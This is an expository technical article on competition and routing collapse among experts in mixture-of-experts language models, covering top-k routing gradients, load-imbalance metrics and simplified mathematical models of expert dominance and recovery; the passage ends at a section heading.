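# Competition and collapse among experts in mixture-of-experts models

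## How a mixture-of-experts layer divides work among its experts

A mixture-of-experts layer in a neural network contains several subnetworks, called experts, and uses only some of them on any given input. A small trained component, the router, scores the experts for each input and sends the input to the few with the highest scores. Many large language models now use these layers because they let a model grow without a proportional increase in computation per word.

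A known weakness of this design is that a few experts can end up receiving most of the inputs if nothing prevents it. An expert learns only from the inputs it receives, so one that receives more may improve faster and then receive more still. Engineers describe this as experts competing and routing collapsing. The process resembles natural selection, but how closely depends on what the experts compete for and how.

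### One token through the layer

A language model processes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. It represents each token as a hidden vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its context. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 43 layers.

In an ordinary, "dense" model, each layer has one feed-forward network that transforms every hidden vector. A sparse layer puts N smaller or equal-sized networks in its place, the experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$. The router holds one vector $r_i$ for each expert, its router direction, and computes the expert's score for a hidden vector $x$ as a dot product:

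$$z_i = r_i \cdot x$$

The score is high when $x$ points the same way as $r_i$. Under top-k routing the layer keeps only the k experts with the highest scores. Call that set $T$. The softmax function then turns the surviving scores into positive routing weights that sum to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{z_j}} \quad (i \in T), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

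Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token arrives with these scores:

| Expert | Score | e^score | Softmax over all four | Routing weight after top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |

The output is $0.73\,E_1(x) + 0.27\,E_2(x)$. Experts 3 and 4 do no computation for this token, although expert 3 scored only half a point below expert 2.

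Some models apply the softmax to all the scores before selecting the top experts, and *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) defines the layer this way. The router still selects the same two experts, with weights of 0.61 and 0.22. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a different function of the score, the square root of a softplus, which also rises with the score and so leaves the ranking unchanged. These models also have shared experts, which process every token and so don't compete for any. In the models' first few layers, a fixed hash of the token's identity picks the experts, so how well an expert performs has no effect on which tokens it receives there.

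Routing lets a model have more parameters (adjustable numbers) without a proportional increase in the computation per token. In *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) gives an approximate rule that each token uses all of the model's always-on parameters but only a fraction k/N of those in the routed experts. Kimi K2, one of Li's examples, sends each token to 8 of its 384 routed experts and uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters per token, about 3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion.

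The extra parameters help. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) raised the number of experts while holding the computation per token roughly constant. With 4,096 experts, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 24% lower than in models with the same computation but without the extra parameters. On a larger body of text, the gains continued up to 65,536 experts and partly reversed at 131,072.

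### What the experts compete for

Gradient descent, the method that trains these models, calculates how a small increase in each parameter would change the model's error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many batches of text.

For a token that went to experts 1 and 2, nothing inside experts 3 and 4 affected the output. No change to their parameters would have changed the error, so gradient descent leaves them as they were. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that with the formulas above the router directions of the losing experts get no update from the token either. (If the softmax comes before the cut, the losing scores still sit in its denominator and those router directions move a little. The experts themselves learn nothing in either case.)

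In the model in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026), the training signal that reaches an expert's output equals the remaining error multiplied by the expert's routing weight, so selected experts with larger weights get stronger signals. In the example, expert 1's signal is 2.7 times as strong as expert 2's.

So the experts compete for tokens, and through tokens for training. The word "compete" implies no striving here. Each token has k places to fill, and training goes where the places go. The usual measure of an expert's success is its load, the fraction of all token assignments in a batch that it receives:

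$$f_i = \frac{\text{assignments to expert } i}{k \times \text{number of tokens}}$$

The loads always sum to one, so one expert can gain load only if others lose it.

### From competing for examples to competing for places

In 1991, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, described a set of small expert networks with a gating network, the ancestor of the router, that gave each expert a share $p_i$ of every training example. Earlier systems had measured only the error of the experts' blended output, $\|d - \sum_i p_i o_i\|^2$, where $d$ is the desired output and $o_i$ is the output of expert $i$. Suppose the target is 10 and two experts with equal shares output 6 and 14. The blend is 10, so the error is zero, although both experts are wrong by 4. Experts trained on this error learn to cancel each other's mistakes, and many of them end up involved in every example.

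Jacobs and colleagues instead penalized each expert for its own error, $\sum_i p_i \|d - o_i\|^2$, which comes to 16 in the same case. Under this rule, training raises an expert's share of an example when its error is smaller than the weighted average of all the experts' errors, and lowers it when its error is larger. Their simulations used a logarithmic variant that makes the best-fitting expert learn faster early in training. In a follow-up study, *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton called the components "competing expert networks".

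The task was to tell four vowels apart across 75 speakers. Mixtures of 4 or 8 very simple experts reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks, and were equally accurate. In every simulation, all but two or three experts ended with shares of practically zero. Engineers now worry about this kind of concentration, but here it did no visible harm. The four vowels form two overlapping pairs, and two or three simple experts were enough to separate them.

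In the 1991 design, every expert computed an answer for every example, so adding experts added computation. Shazeer and colleagues made the layer sparse by using only the experts with the top k scores. They added random noise to the scores to help spread the load, and built layers with thousands of experts inside a recurrent language model. They also reported that the router tended to settle on the same few experts.

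The sparse layer's output is again a blend of expert outputs, and the training loss is computed on that blend. Once the router has chosen two experts for a token, they can correct each other, like the pair with outputs 6 and 14. Experts now compete for selection, at the cutoff between the k-th highest router score and the next one down.

The inputs routed to a modern expert are also harder to describe than a pair of vowels. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features of the hidden vector that best predicted the choice of that expert and sorted them by meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, one expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with 1 for a single coherent subject and about 16.6 for random assignment. Each expert appears to have a set of small, mostly unrelated specialities that is slightly more coherent than chance.

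### Three different things called collapse

Papers in this field use "collapse" for at least three conditions, sometimes within one paragraph.

Routing collapse, or expert collapse, is a load imbalance in which the router sends most tokens to a few experts. In extreme cases, some of the others become dead experts, which receive almost no tokens and so almost no training.

Representation collapse concerns the hidden vectors that the router reads. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, derived it from the part of the gradient that flows back through the router into the hidden vector. This part is always a weighted sum of router directions, $\sum_j c_j r_j$, so it can move hidden vectors only within the space that the N router directions span, and it tends to pull tokens that share an expert closer together. In their models, N was 32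 and the hidden vectors had 768 entries, so the router directions spanned at most 32 of the 768 dimensions.

This pull does not prove that collapse occurs, because the rest of the gradient does not pass through the router and is not restricted in the same way. The measurements are consistent with mild collapse. Chi and colleagues tracked the ratio of the spread of vectors within groups to the spread between groups. In a standard sparse model, this ratio fell throughout training but never came near zero. It fell even though the training objective included a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of experts. The same model still beat a dense one on a set of multilingual tasks, 63.8 to 61.4, and a model with a router redesigned to reduce the pull scored 65.3.

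The third condition is similarity among the experts or among their router directions. Two experts that compute the same function can split its tokens evenly, so their loads will look perfect. The usual measure for router directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models, each with a billion parameters, from the same starting point. One had a load-balancing loss and a second penalty on the size of the scores. The other had routing biases, which are small corrections to the scores when experts are picked. In three sampled layers, the mean similarity between router directions was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, compared with 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the biases.

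Balancing does not seem to have this effect in every router. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) studies a differently designed router with eight experts, in which the balancing penalty made the experts' routing parameters slightly less similar. Their mean similarity was −0.026 with the penalty and −0.004 without it.

A constructed example shows that each condition can occur alone. It has four experts, top-1 routing and hidden vectors with eight entries. Each expert's router direction has a 1 in a different one of the first four entries and zeros elsewhere. Each token's hidden vector has a 2 in one of the first four entries, zeros in the other three, and varied values in the last four.

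| Case | Loads (%) | Dimensions the hidden vectors fill | Similarity of router directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collapse | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 8 | 0 |
| Uneven load: most tokens have their 2 in the first position | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Representation collapse: the last four entries shrink to zero | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 0 |
| Alike directions: every router direction gains a 2 in the eighth entry | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 8 | 0.80 |

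In the last case, the router directions have become very similar, but the routing has not changed at all. This is because the common part adds the same amount to all four of a token's scores, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Ahrac and colleagues argue that similar directions make it harder for the softmax to distinguish experts, but that follows only if the differences between scores shrink in absolute terms, which cosine similarity does not measure. Their two models also ended up with nearly equal training perplexity, 15.09 with the loss and 15.01 with the biases.

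### Measuring imbalance

For load itself there are three common measures. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean. The ratio of maximum to mean load compares the busiest expert with the average one; some papers subtract 1 from it and call the result MaxVio. Routing entropy is $-\sum_i f_i \ln f_i$, usually divided by $\ln N$ so that it runs from 0 (one expert takes everything) to 1 (perfectly even). Raising e to the undivided entropy gives an effective number of experts. For four experts:

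| Loads (%) | Coefficient of variation | Maximum / mean | Normalised entropy | Effective experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.45 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 3.6 |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5 | 1.39 | 3.40 | 0.42 | 1.8 |

The row with a dead expert has a lower, and therefore better, maximum-to-mean ratio than the row above it, where every expert is working. The ratio is useful to engineers because the busiest expert can hold up all the hardware, but it does not reliably reveal dead experts. Its maximum, N/k, also depends on the layer. Shazeer and colleagues measured a ratio of 17.80 in a model without any balancing penalty. The model had 256 experts and used 4 per token, so the maximum was 64.

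An expert's load is the number of tokens assigned to it, whatever their weights, and its routing mass is its share of the routing weights. Experts can have equal routing mass but unequal loads, because one may receive a few tokens at high weight and another many tokens at low weight. When Shazeer and colleagues penalised only uneven routing mass, the coefficient of variation was 0.06 for routing mass and 0.17 for load. When they penalised only uneven load, it was 0.22 for routing mass and 0.04 for load.

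Entropy needs the most care because two quantities share the name. *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses normalised routing entropy to measure how evenly decisions are spread across the experts, as in the table. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) computes entropy from the router's output for each input and then averages. As Xu and colleagues note, individual inputs can concentrate on different experts while the total loads stay balanced. Suppose a router gives 97% of its weight to one expert for every token, and favours each of four experts for a different quarter of the tokens. The per-token entropy is about 0.12 because the weight for each token is concentrated on one expert, while the entropy of the loads is 1 because the four experts receive equal loads. In the multimodal study, the effective number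 of experts per input rose from 1.88 to 3.25 between two designs, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

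## Mathematical models of how one expert comes to dominate

The usual explanation of collapse has two steps. An expert improves because the router sends it tokens, and the improvement then raises its score, so the router sends it more. The first step follows directly from the training gradients, but the second follows only under certain conditions. Several simplified models address when a small lead grows into dominance and how long it lasts.

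### The loop in the gradients

Take one token $x$ and the set $T$ of experts chosen for it, with layer output $y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i E_i(x)$. Let $\delta = \partial L/\partial y$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that output, so that a small move of $y$ against $\delta$ lowers the loss. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of expert $i$, the chain rule gives, for each selected expert,

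$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i \left(\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{\!\top} \delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i\, \delta \cdot \big(E_i(x) - y\big)$$

Both are zero for unselected experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in mixture-of-experts models, gives both formulas for a layer that applies the softmax after choosing the top k.

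The routing weight $p_i$ multiplies both gradients, but the second also depends on how the expert's output differs from the blend. Gradient descent raises a selected expert's score only if moving the blend towards that expert's output would lower the loss.

The top two experts for the token discussed earlier have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the target is 10, expert 1 outputs 9 and expert 2 outputs 5, the blend is 7.92. In this simplified example, the loss is half the squared error, and training adjusts outputs and scores directly. With a learning rate of 0.1, expert 1's output rises by 0.15 and expert 2's by 0.06. Expert 1's score rises by 0.16, expert 2's falls by the same amount, and expert 1's weight becomes 0.79. Expert 1 is now more accurate and more heavily weighted, so it will get an even larger share of the next training signal.

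Expert 3 narrowly missed selection. Suppose it would have output exactly 10. Nothing in the calculation depends on that, so the router can't learn that it passed over the best expert. What happens to expert 3's score depends on a detail that looks minor, namely whether the softmax comes before or after the cut:

| Expert | Output it gives or would give | Selected | Score change, softmax after the cut | Score change, softmax before the cut |
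|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | yes | +0.16 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | yes | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 10 | no | 0 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | no | 0 | −0.07 |

When the softmax comes after selection, the changes in the selected experts' scores always sum to zero, so as a group they do not gain on the unselected experts. If the example continues, the loop strengthens one selected expert while expert 2's score falls, dropping below expert 3's after six steps. Expert 3 then takes expert 2's place.

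When the softmax comes before the top-k cut, an unselected expert's score has the gradient $-p_j\, \delta \cdot y$. The score falls whenever a larger output from the selected experts would reduce the error, no matter how good the unselected expert is. In the table, expert 3's score falls faster than expert 2's, although expert 2 is the worst of the three. *VER* (2025), a paper on vision models for robots, describes the updates to inactive experts as weak and independent of their outputs, and concludes that these experts may never re-enter the top k even if they could lower the loss. The description "weak" fits a layer with hundreds of experts, where most weights are tiny, but not a layer with four.

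A layer with k = 1 can't use the first arrangement on its own, because the single selected expert always has weight 1. The layer's output then equals that expert's output, and the gradient with respect to the scores is zero. Another option is to change the backward pass. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a "straight-through" method that computes the output from only the top k experts but calculates gradients as if all experts had been selected, so every expert's routing weight receives a gradient.

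The analysis so far covers only one token. *Router Drift Control* notes that an expert that loses one token may still learn from others. Whether it does so often enough depends on how learning from one token affects the routing of the next.

### Experts and router directions learn from the same tokens

The layer uses each expert's router direction $r_i$ for every token. Ahrac and colleagues worked out how updates to this direction relate to updates inside the expert.

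The score is $z_i = r_i \cdot x$, so its gradient with respect to $r_i$ is a number times $x$. The experts in recent models begin by multiplying $x$ by two matrices, called gate and up, and each row $w_{i,k}$ of these matrices also takes a dot product with $x$. The gradients therefore have the same form:

$$\nabla_{r_i} L = c_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{w_{i,k}} L = d_{i,k}\, x$$

The numbers $c_i$ and $d_{i,k}$ differ, and either can be negative, but both updates lie along $x$. A step that adds $0.01x$ to $r_i$ raises expert $i$'s score for another token $x'$ by $0.01\, x \cdot x'$, so tokens that resemble $x$ also become more likely to be routed to expert $i$. The same step also shifts the expert's input rows along $x$, which changes how they respond to the same tokens. Over many steps, the router direction and the expert's input rows become differently weighted sums of the same hidden vectors.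 Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

They looked for traces of it in three open models: OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They fed each model 1,000 English Wikipedia article titles and, at the last token of each title, recorded every selected expert's router score and the size of the vectors that its gate and up matrices produced. The expert does not use the score to compute these vectors. In all three models, selected experts with higher scores tended to produce larger vectors.

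The comparison between selected and unselected experts on the same tokens was less consistent. The differences below are in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that selected experts responded more strongly:

| Model | Gate | Layers with a positive gate difference | Up | Layers with a positive up difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 | 16 of 16 | +0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3 | +0.17 | 48 of 48 | −0.01 | 13 of 48 |
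| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | 22 of 40 | +0.28 | 39 of 40 |

Only OLMoE shows the expected pattern in both matrices, while each of the larger models shows it clearly in one. The derivation allows for such exceptions because the optimiser AdamW, which most of these training runs use in some form, rescales each parameter's update separately. Two gradients that point the same way can therefore produce updates that don't. Ahrac and colleagues say that a shared history of inputs makes alignment likely but does not guarantee it.

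A token with an unusually long hidden vector could raise both the score and the response for any expert. To control for this, Ahrac and colleagues shuffled which router direction belonged to which expert in a model they had trained. After the start of training, the correlation between score and response was higher for true pairs on routed tokens than for shuffled pairs. In OLMoE, the correlation was present at the earliest checkpoint they examined, after 5,000 steps. It weakened after 20,000 steps but stayed positive through 1.22 million.

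They also intervened in OLMoE, one layer at a time. Holding the choice of experts and the routing weights fixed, they removed the component along each selected expert's router direction from that expert's input. For comparison, they did the same with 32 other directions taken from the same experts' matrices. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median comparison direction. In the remaining layer, the loss fell slightly. Experts evidently use information along their router directions, but it usually isn't the most important information they use. The router direction mattered more than all 32 comparison directions in only one layer.

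If router directions mostly summarise past tokens, a plain average of those tokens might work nearly as well as learned directions. Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned directions in a billion-parameter model with running averages of the hidden vectors that each expert had received, and used routing biases to keep the loads even. Training perplexity was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of biases. The gap was larger for rare tokens and for tokens whose scores were close to the cutoff, and it vanished for the most frequent tokens.

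This is good evidence that experts and their router directions develop together, but not that the process favours domination by one expert. The same coupling could equally give each expert its own group of similar tokens and leave the loads fairly even. Whether one expert's lead grows depends on how strong the reinforcement is compared with whatever counteracts it.

### Kiselev's two-expert model

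Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, drops the experts' computations altogether and keeps only the reinforcement. Two experts have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. At each step the router picks one at random, with softmax probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{e^{s_1/T} + e^{s_2/T}}$$

where $T$ is now a number called the temperature. At a low temperature, small differences between scores have large effects on the choice. Both scores then change:

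$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + \eta\,\big(a\,[i \text{ was chosen}] - \gamma s_i + b_i\big)$$

The bracket is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the other. The chosen expert receives a reward $a$, every score decays at rate $\gamma$, and $b_i$ is a constant external input that represents an asymmetry in the data or the architecture. If the step size $\eta$ is small, the random choices average out and the scores follow $ds_i/dt = a p_i - \gamma s_i + b_i$.

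Subtracting one equation from the other leaves a single equation for the gap $y = s_1 - s_2$ (Kiselev's symbol, unrelated to the layer output above). With $h = b_1 - b_2$, and because $p_1 - p_2 = \tanh(y/2T)$,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a \tanh\!\left(\frac{y}{2T}\right) - \gamma y + h$$

The first term is the reinforcement that the leader gets from its extra load, and the second is the decay that shrinks the gap. When $h = 0$, neither expert has an outside advantage. If the gap is also small, $\tanh(y/2T)$ is close to $y/2T$, and the equation becomes $dy/dt \approx (a/2T - \gamma)\,y$. The gap then shrinks to zero if $a < 2\gamma T$ and grows if $a > 2\gamma T$, so the tipping point is $a = 2\gamma T$.

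The gap eventually stops growing. The difference in load can't exceed 1, so reinforcement can't exceed $a$, while decay keeps rising with the gap. Above the tipping point, the model therefore has two stable states, one with each expert ahead, and the even split between them is unstable.

With $\gamma = T = 1$ the tipping point is at $a = 2$. At $a = 3$, a small lead doubles about every 1.4 time units at first and settles where $3\tanh(y/2) = y$, at $y \approx 2.58$. The leader then has 92.9% of the load and the other expert 7.1%. Loads become very uneven soon after the tipping point:

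| Reinforcement a | Leader's load | Opposing bias needed to reverse the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 2.2 | 75% | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 86% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 93% | 0.42 |
| 4.0 | 98% | 1.07 |

The last column comes from Kiselev's formula for the bias at which the leader's stable state disappears:

$$H(a) = 2\gamma T\,(\sinh q \cosh q - q), \qquad \cosh q = \sqrt{a/(2\gamma T)}$$

At $a = 3$, the critical bias is 0.415. Suppose expert 1 leads and a bias towards expert 2 slowly grows from zero. Expert 1's load falls from 93% to 79% as the bias reaches 0.415. Just past that value, no stable state with expert 1 ahead remains, and its load drops to about 4%. Expert 2 then stays ahead even if the bias returns to zero, and loses its lead only when the bias exceeds 0.415 in expert 1's favour. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and if real routers have it, removing the cause of an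 imbalance may not remove the imbalance.

For N experts, Kiselev shows that the even split becomes unstable at $a = N\gamma T$. This threshold rises with N, but it applies only to small deviations from an even split, so it doesn't establish that large layers are safer. With 64 experts and $\gamma = T = 1$, the threshold is 64, yet at $a = 10$ the same equations also have a stable state in which one expert takes 99.7% of the load. A layer that starts out even would therefore stay even, unless something made it very uneven, in which case it would stay uneven. Kiselev warns that the N-expert threshold is no substitute for a full analysis.

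Simulations of the original random rule, using batches of tokens instead of single choices, closely followed the averaged equation and showed hysteresis loops of about the predicted width. Kiselev also added a penalty that lowers an expert's score in proportion to its excess load. A penalty of strength $\rho$ acts like reducing the reinforcement from $a$ to $a - \rho$, and in the simulations the loop nearly closed when $a - \rho$ was about $2\gamma T$. These simulations test the mathematics of the averaging, but not whether a neural network behaves like the rule.

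Kiselev trained three small models, each with two experts. The first had to fit a function made of two nearly straight pieces with a jump between them at zero. Each expert could represent one straight line, and the router blended the two smoothly. When an artificial bias towards one expert was weak, the model used both and correctly put the boundary near zero. A strong bias shifted all the load to one expert and increased the error.

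The second model had the same task but sent each input to a single expert. Without a balancing penalty, even a modest bias pushed almost all inputs to one expert. At a fixed bias of 2, weak penalties hardly helped, but penalties above a certain strength substantially reduced both the imbalance and the error. The third model classified small images of handwritten digits. Stronger biases again gave more uneven loads and lower accuracy, and a penalty prevented most of the damage. Kiselev had to restrict the experts to a four-number bottleneck to see these effects. With wide experts, one could do the whole task, so collapse hardly reduced accuracy.

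Small trained networks amplify a bias, and penalties counteract it. The evidence for spontaneous collapse is weaker, since the main experiments imposed the bias from outside, and the smooth model learned a sensible division of labour when the bias was small. This is probably because Kiselev's rule rewards an expert for being chosen, whatever it outputs, whereas the score gradient in a real layer rewards it for doing better than the experts' blended output. The constant $a$ has no obvious counterpart in a language model, and Kiselev doesn't estimate one.

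### Why a suppressed expert recovers slowly

Suppose an expert has fallen to a very small share of the routing weight for some input, and then conditions change so that it would do better than the others. Xu and colleagues calculated how long the expert takes to recover when the router trains by gradient descent. They assume that the routing weights $p_i$ change smoothly and that every expert contributes to the output, however small its weight.

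Raising expert $i$'s score by a small amount raises its weight by $p_i(1 - p_i)$ times that amount and lowers the weight of each other expert $j$ by $p_i p_j$ times that amount. These rates of change form the softmax Jacobian, $J(p) = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$. As an expert's weight approaches zero, so do all entries in its row and column.

Gradient descent on the scores runs into this matrix twice. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $p_i$, so that a lower $g_i$ means a more useful expert. Working back from weights to scores multiplies $g$ by $J(p)$, and the scores move in the opposite direction, at rate $-J(p)g$. Converting that movement of the scores back into a movement of the weights multiplies it by $J(p)$ again:

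$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -J(p)^2 g$$

The replicator equation, the standard equation of selection, has only one factor. In it, a type's share grows in proportion to the share itself times the type's advantage over the average:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(\bar g - g_i), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -J(p)\,g$$

where $\bar g = \sum_j p_j g_j$. For two experts, let $p$ be the weight of the suppressed one and $\Delta$ its advantage. Gradient descent gives $dp/dt = 2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$ and the replicator equation gives $dp/dt = p(1-p)\Delta$. At a weight of 0.1%, the first rate is about 500 times smaller.

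Integrating the two equations with a constant advantage of 1 gives the time needed to reach 5%:

| Starting weight | Gradient descent on scores | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 494 | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 4,996 | 6.3 |

Cutting an expert's starting weight to a tenth makes its recovery take about ten times as long under gradient descent, but adds only 2.3 time units under the replicator equation. About half of the 494 time units that recovery takes under gradient descent are spent raising the weight from 0.1% to 0.2%. The extra factor in gradient descent also slows decline, so a failing expert's weight shrinks very slowly once it is small. Gradient descent in this model therefore tends to leave experts stuck at low weights without fully eliminating them.

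*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), a paper on agents that learn to play games, argues that the extra factor makes actions slow to recover once an agent has almost stopped using them. It also shows that the replicator version adapts faster when the opponent or the payoffs change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out that a different training method, natural gradient ascent, produces the exact replicator equation because it corrects for the way softmax distorts distances. Ordinary gradient descent on router scores is therefore closely related to replicator dynamics but not an instance of it, which bears on whether the competition counts as selection.

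With more than two experts, recovery depends on the rivals as well. For a suppressed expert with weight $x$, Xu and colleagues split the rate of change into two parts:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\Big[\Lambda + x\,(1 + \lVert w \rVert^2)\,\Delta\Big]$$

Here $w$ gives each other expert's share of the remaining weight, and $\Delta$ is the suppressed expert's advantage over their weighted average. The covariance $\Lambda$ is positive when the other experts with the most weight are the least useful, and negative when they are the most useful.

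The expert's own advantage is multiplied by an additional factor of $x$, but $\Lambda$ is not, so at low weights the state of the rivals can matter more than the suppressed expert's own performance. Suppose the suppressed expert has a weight of 0.1%, and two rivals split the rest 90 to 10. If the leading rival's $g$ is higher than the other's by 1, $\Lambda$ is 0.072. An advantage of 1 for the suppressed expert contributes only 0.0018, about a fortieth as much. A leader that starts to do badly therefore loses weight quickly, and if $\Lambda$ stays positive, the suppressed expert's recovery time grows only with the logarithm of $1/x$, as in the replicator equation. If the leading rival is instead the better of the two by the same margin, $\Lambda$ is −0.072, and the suppressed expert keeps losing weight despite its advantage.

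Xu and colleagues checked these formulas by integrating equations built to satisfy the assumptions, and the times agreed to within one part in a million. This confirms the derivation but doesn't show that the formulas apply to language models. They tested that more directly in a small transformer, where removing part of the router's gradient delayed recovery.

### What happens in the long run

Xu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, slow recovery does not necessarily mean suppressed experts are lost for good. The result depends on whether the experts themselves can learn.

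If the experts are fixed, the router can only learn how to blend their outputs, and the best blend may exclude some experts. In one example, three experts have outputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (0.35, −0.20). Any weight on the third expert moves the blend away from the target, so the best mixture is 65% of the first and 35% of the second. The third expert's weight starts at one third and slowly tends to zero. It is still about 0.16% at time 2,000.

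If the experts also train, at any fixed positive rate, every expert keeps a positive weight forever. Trainable experts can adjust their outputs until the blend matches the target, and Xu and colleagues show that the remaining error then shrinks exponentially. The gradients on the router scores shrink with it, so each score changes by only a finite total amount. Because a softmax of finite scores is never zero, the weights settle at positive values.

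Here the losing experts keep some weight because the training error falls to zero, which stops the weights from changing before theirs reach zero. This can happen even if the losing experts never become better than the winners. When experts learn much more slowly than the router, the two results apply in sequence. For a long time the weights behave as if the experts were fixed, and an expert's weight can become negligible. Later, changes in the experts stop the process while that weight is still above zero.

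"Above zero" is a weak guarantee. The theorem gives a minimum for each expert's weight:

$$p_i(t) \ge \frac{p_i(0)}{p_i(0) + e^{2C}\,(1 - p_i(0))}, \qquad C = \frac{n B \rho}{\eta}$$

In this formula $n$ is the number of experts, $\rho$ the initial error, $\eta$ the experts' learning rate relative to the router's, and $B$ the size of the initial outputs plus $n\rho$. For two experts with equal starting weights, and with the initial error, the initial output size and $\eta$ all equal to 1, $C$ is 6 and the minimum weight is about 0.0006%. If the experts learn at a tenth of that rate, the minimum is roughly $10^{-52}$. Actual weights may stay well above these bounds. The theorem rules out extinction, but guaranteeing such small weights would make little practical difference to a language model.

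The proof also assumes a single target shared by all experts, outputs that can move freely to any value, and a squared error that training can reduce to zero. Language models meet none of these conditions exactly. Each expert processes many different tokens with the same parameters, and text is never fully predictable, so the error doesn't reach zero and the router's gradients needn't either.

### What the models leave out

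The most serious omission is hard top-k selection. In Xu and colleagues' equations, an expert with a weight of 0.1% still receives 0.1% of the training signal. In a real layer, an expert that ranks below the cutoff for every token gets no gradient from the task. Because that gradient drives recovery in the smooth model, the model's recovery time of 494 time units does not apply to such an expert.

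Such an expert can come back only through changes elsewhere. Earlier layers may alter the hidden vectors, a rival's score may fall, or noise or a balancing rule may raise the expert's score enough for it to be selected. Kiselev's model with a single selected expert had regions in which one expert was effectively dead and recovery was much harder than the smooth equation predicts. Kiselev concedes that the smooth theory doesn't cover these regions.

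Hard selection doesn't always favour the leader. In the four-expert example with the softmax after the cut, expert 3's score stayed constant while expert 2's declined, which allowed expert 3 to be selected. In a smooth model, all four scores would have kept changing. Top-k selection can lock an expert out or preserve it until a place opens, depending on whether the softmax comes before or after the cut and how far the expert is from the cutoff.

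Kiselev's analysis also gives each expert one score for all tokens, so an expert with 93% of the weight is dominant by definition. In a real layer, an expert with 93% of the weight for one kind of token could simply be specialised, with other experts equally strong on other kinds. In the trained regression model, for example, the router sent nearly all inputs below zero to one expert and nearly all inputs above zero to the other.

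Receiving more tokens also doesn't necessarily make an expert better. If different kinds of tokens call for conflicting changes to the same parameters, an expert that receives too many kinds may improve at none of them. This would limit dominance, but neither Kiselev's equations nor those of Xu and colleagues include it. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, trained routers on mixtures of text-classification tasks with an added objective that groups examples whose gradients agree. In one set of experiments, average accuracy was 1.07 percentage points higher than with routers trained on the task alone. The gain is small, but it suggests that which examples share an expert affects accuracy separately from how many there are.

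Finally, the recovery times assume plain gradient descent. AdamW and its relatives divide each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If a suppressed expert's router gradients were all small, this division would enlarge its updates and cancel much of one of the two Jacobian factors. The recovery time would then be closer to that of the replicator equation. Xu and colleagues have an exact formula that holds for any optimiser, but it adds up the score changes that training produced and doesn't predict their size.

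## Training experiments that weaken or remove balancing

Training the same model with and without a balancing rule directly tests whether a real network collapses when nothing balances it, and how a collapse affects accuracy. Simplified equations can't settle either question. In most such experiments, the experts' loads become very uneven without the rule. The effect on accuracy ranges from large to undetectable, and seems to depend mainly on how much the idle experts would have contributed.

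### The first reports

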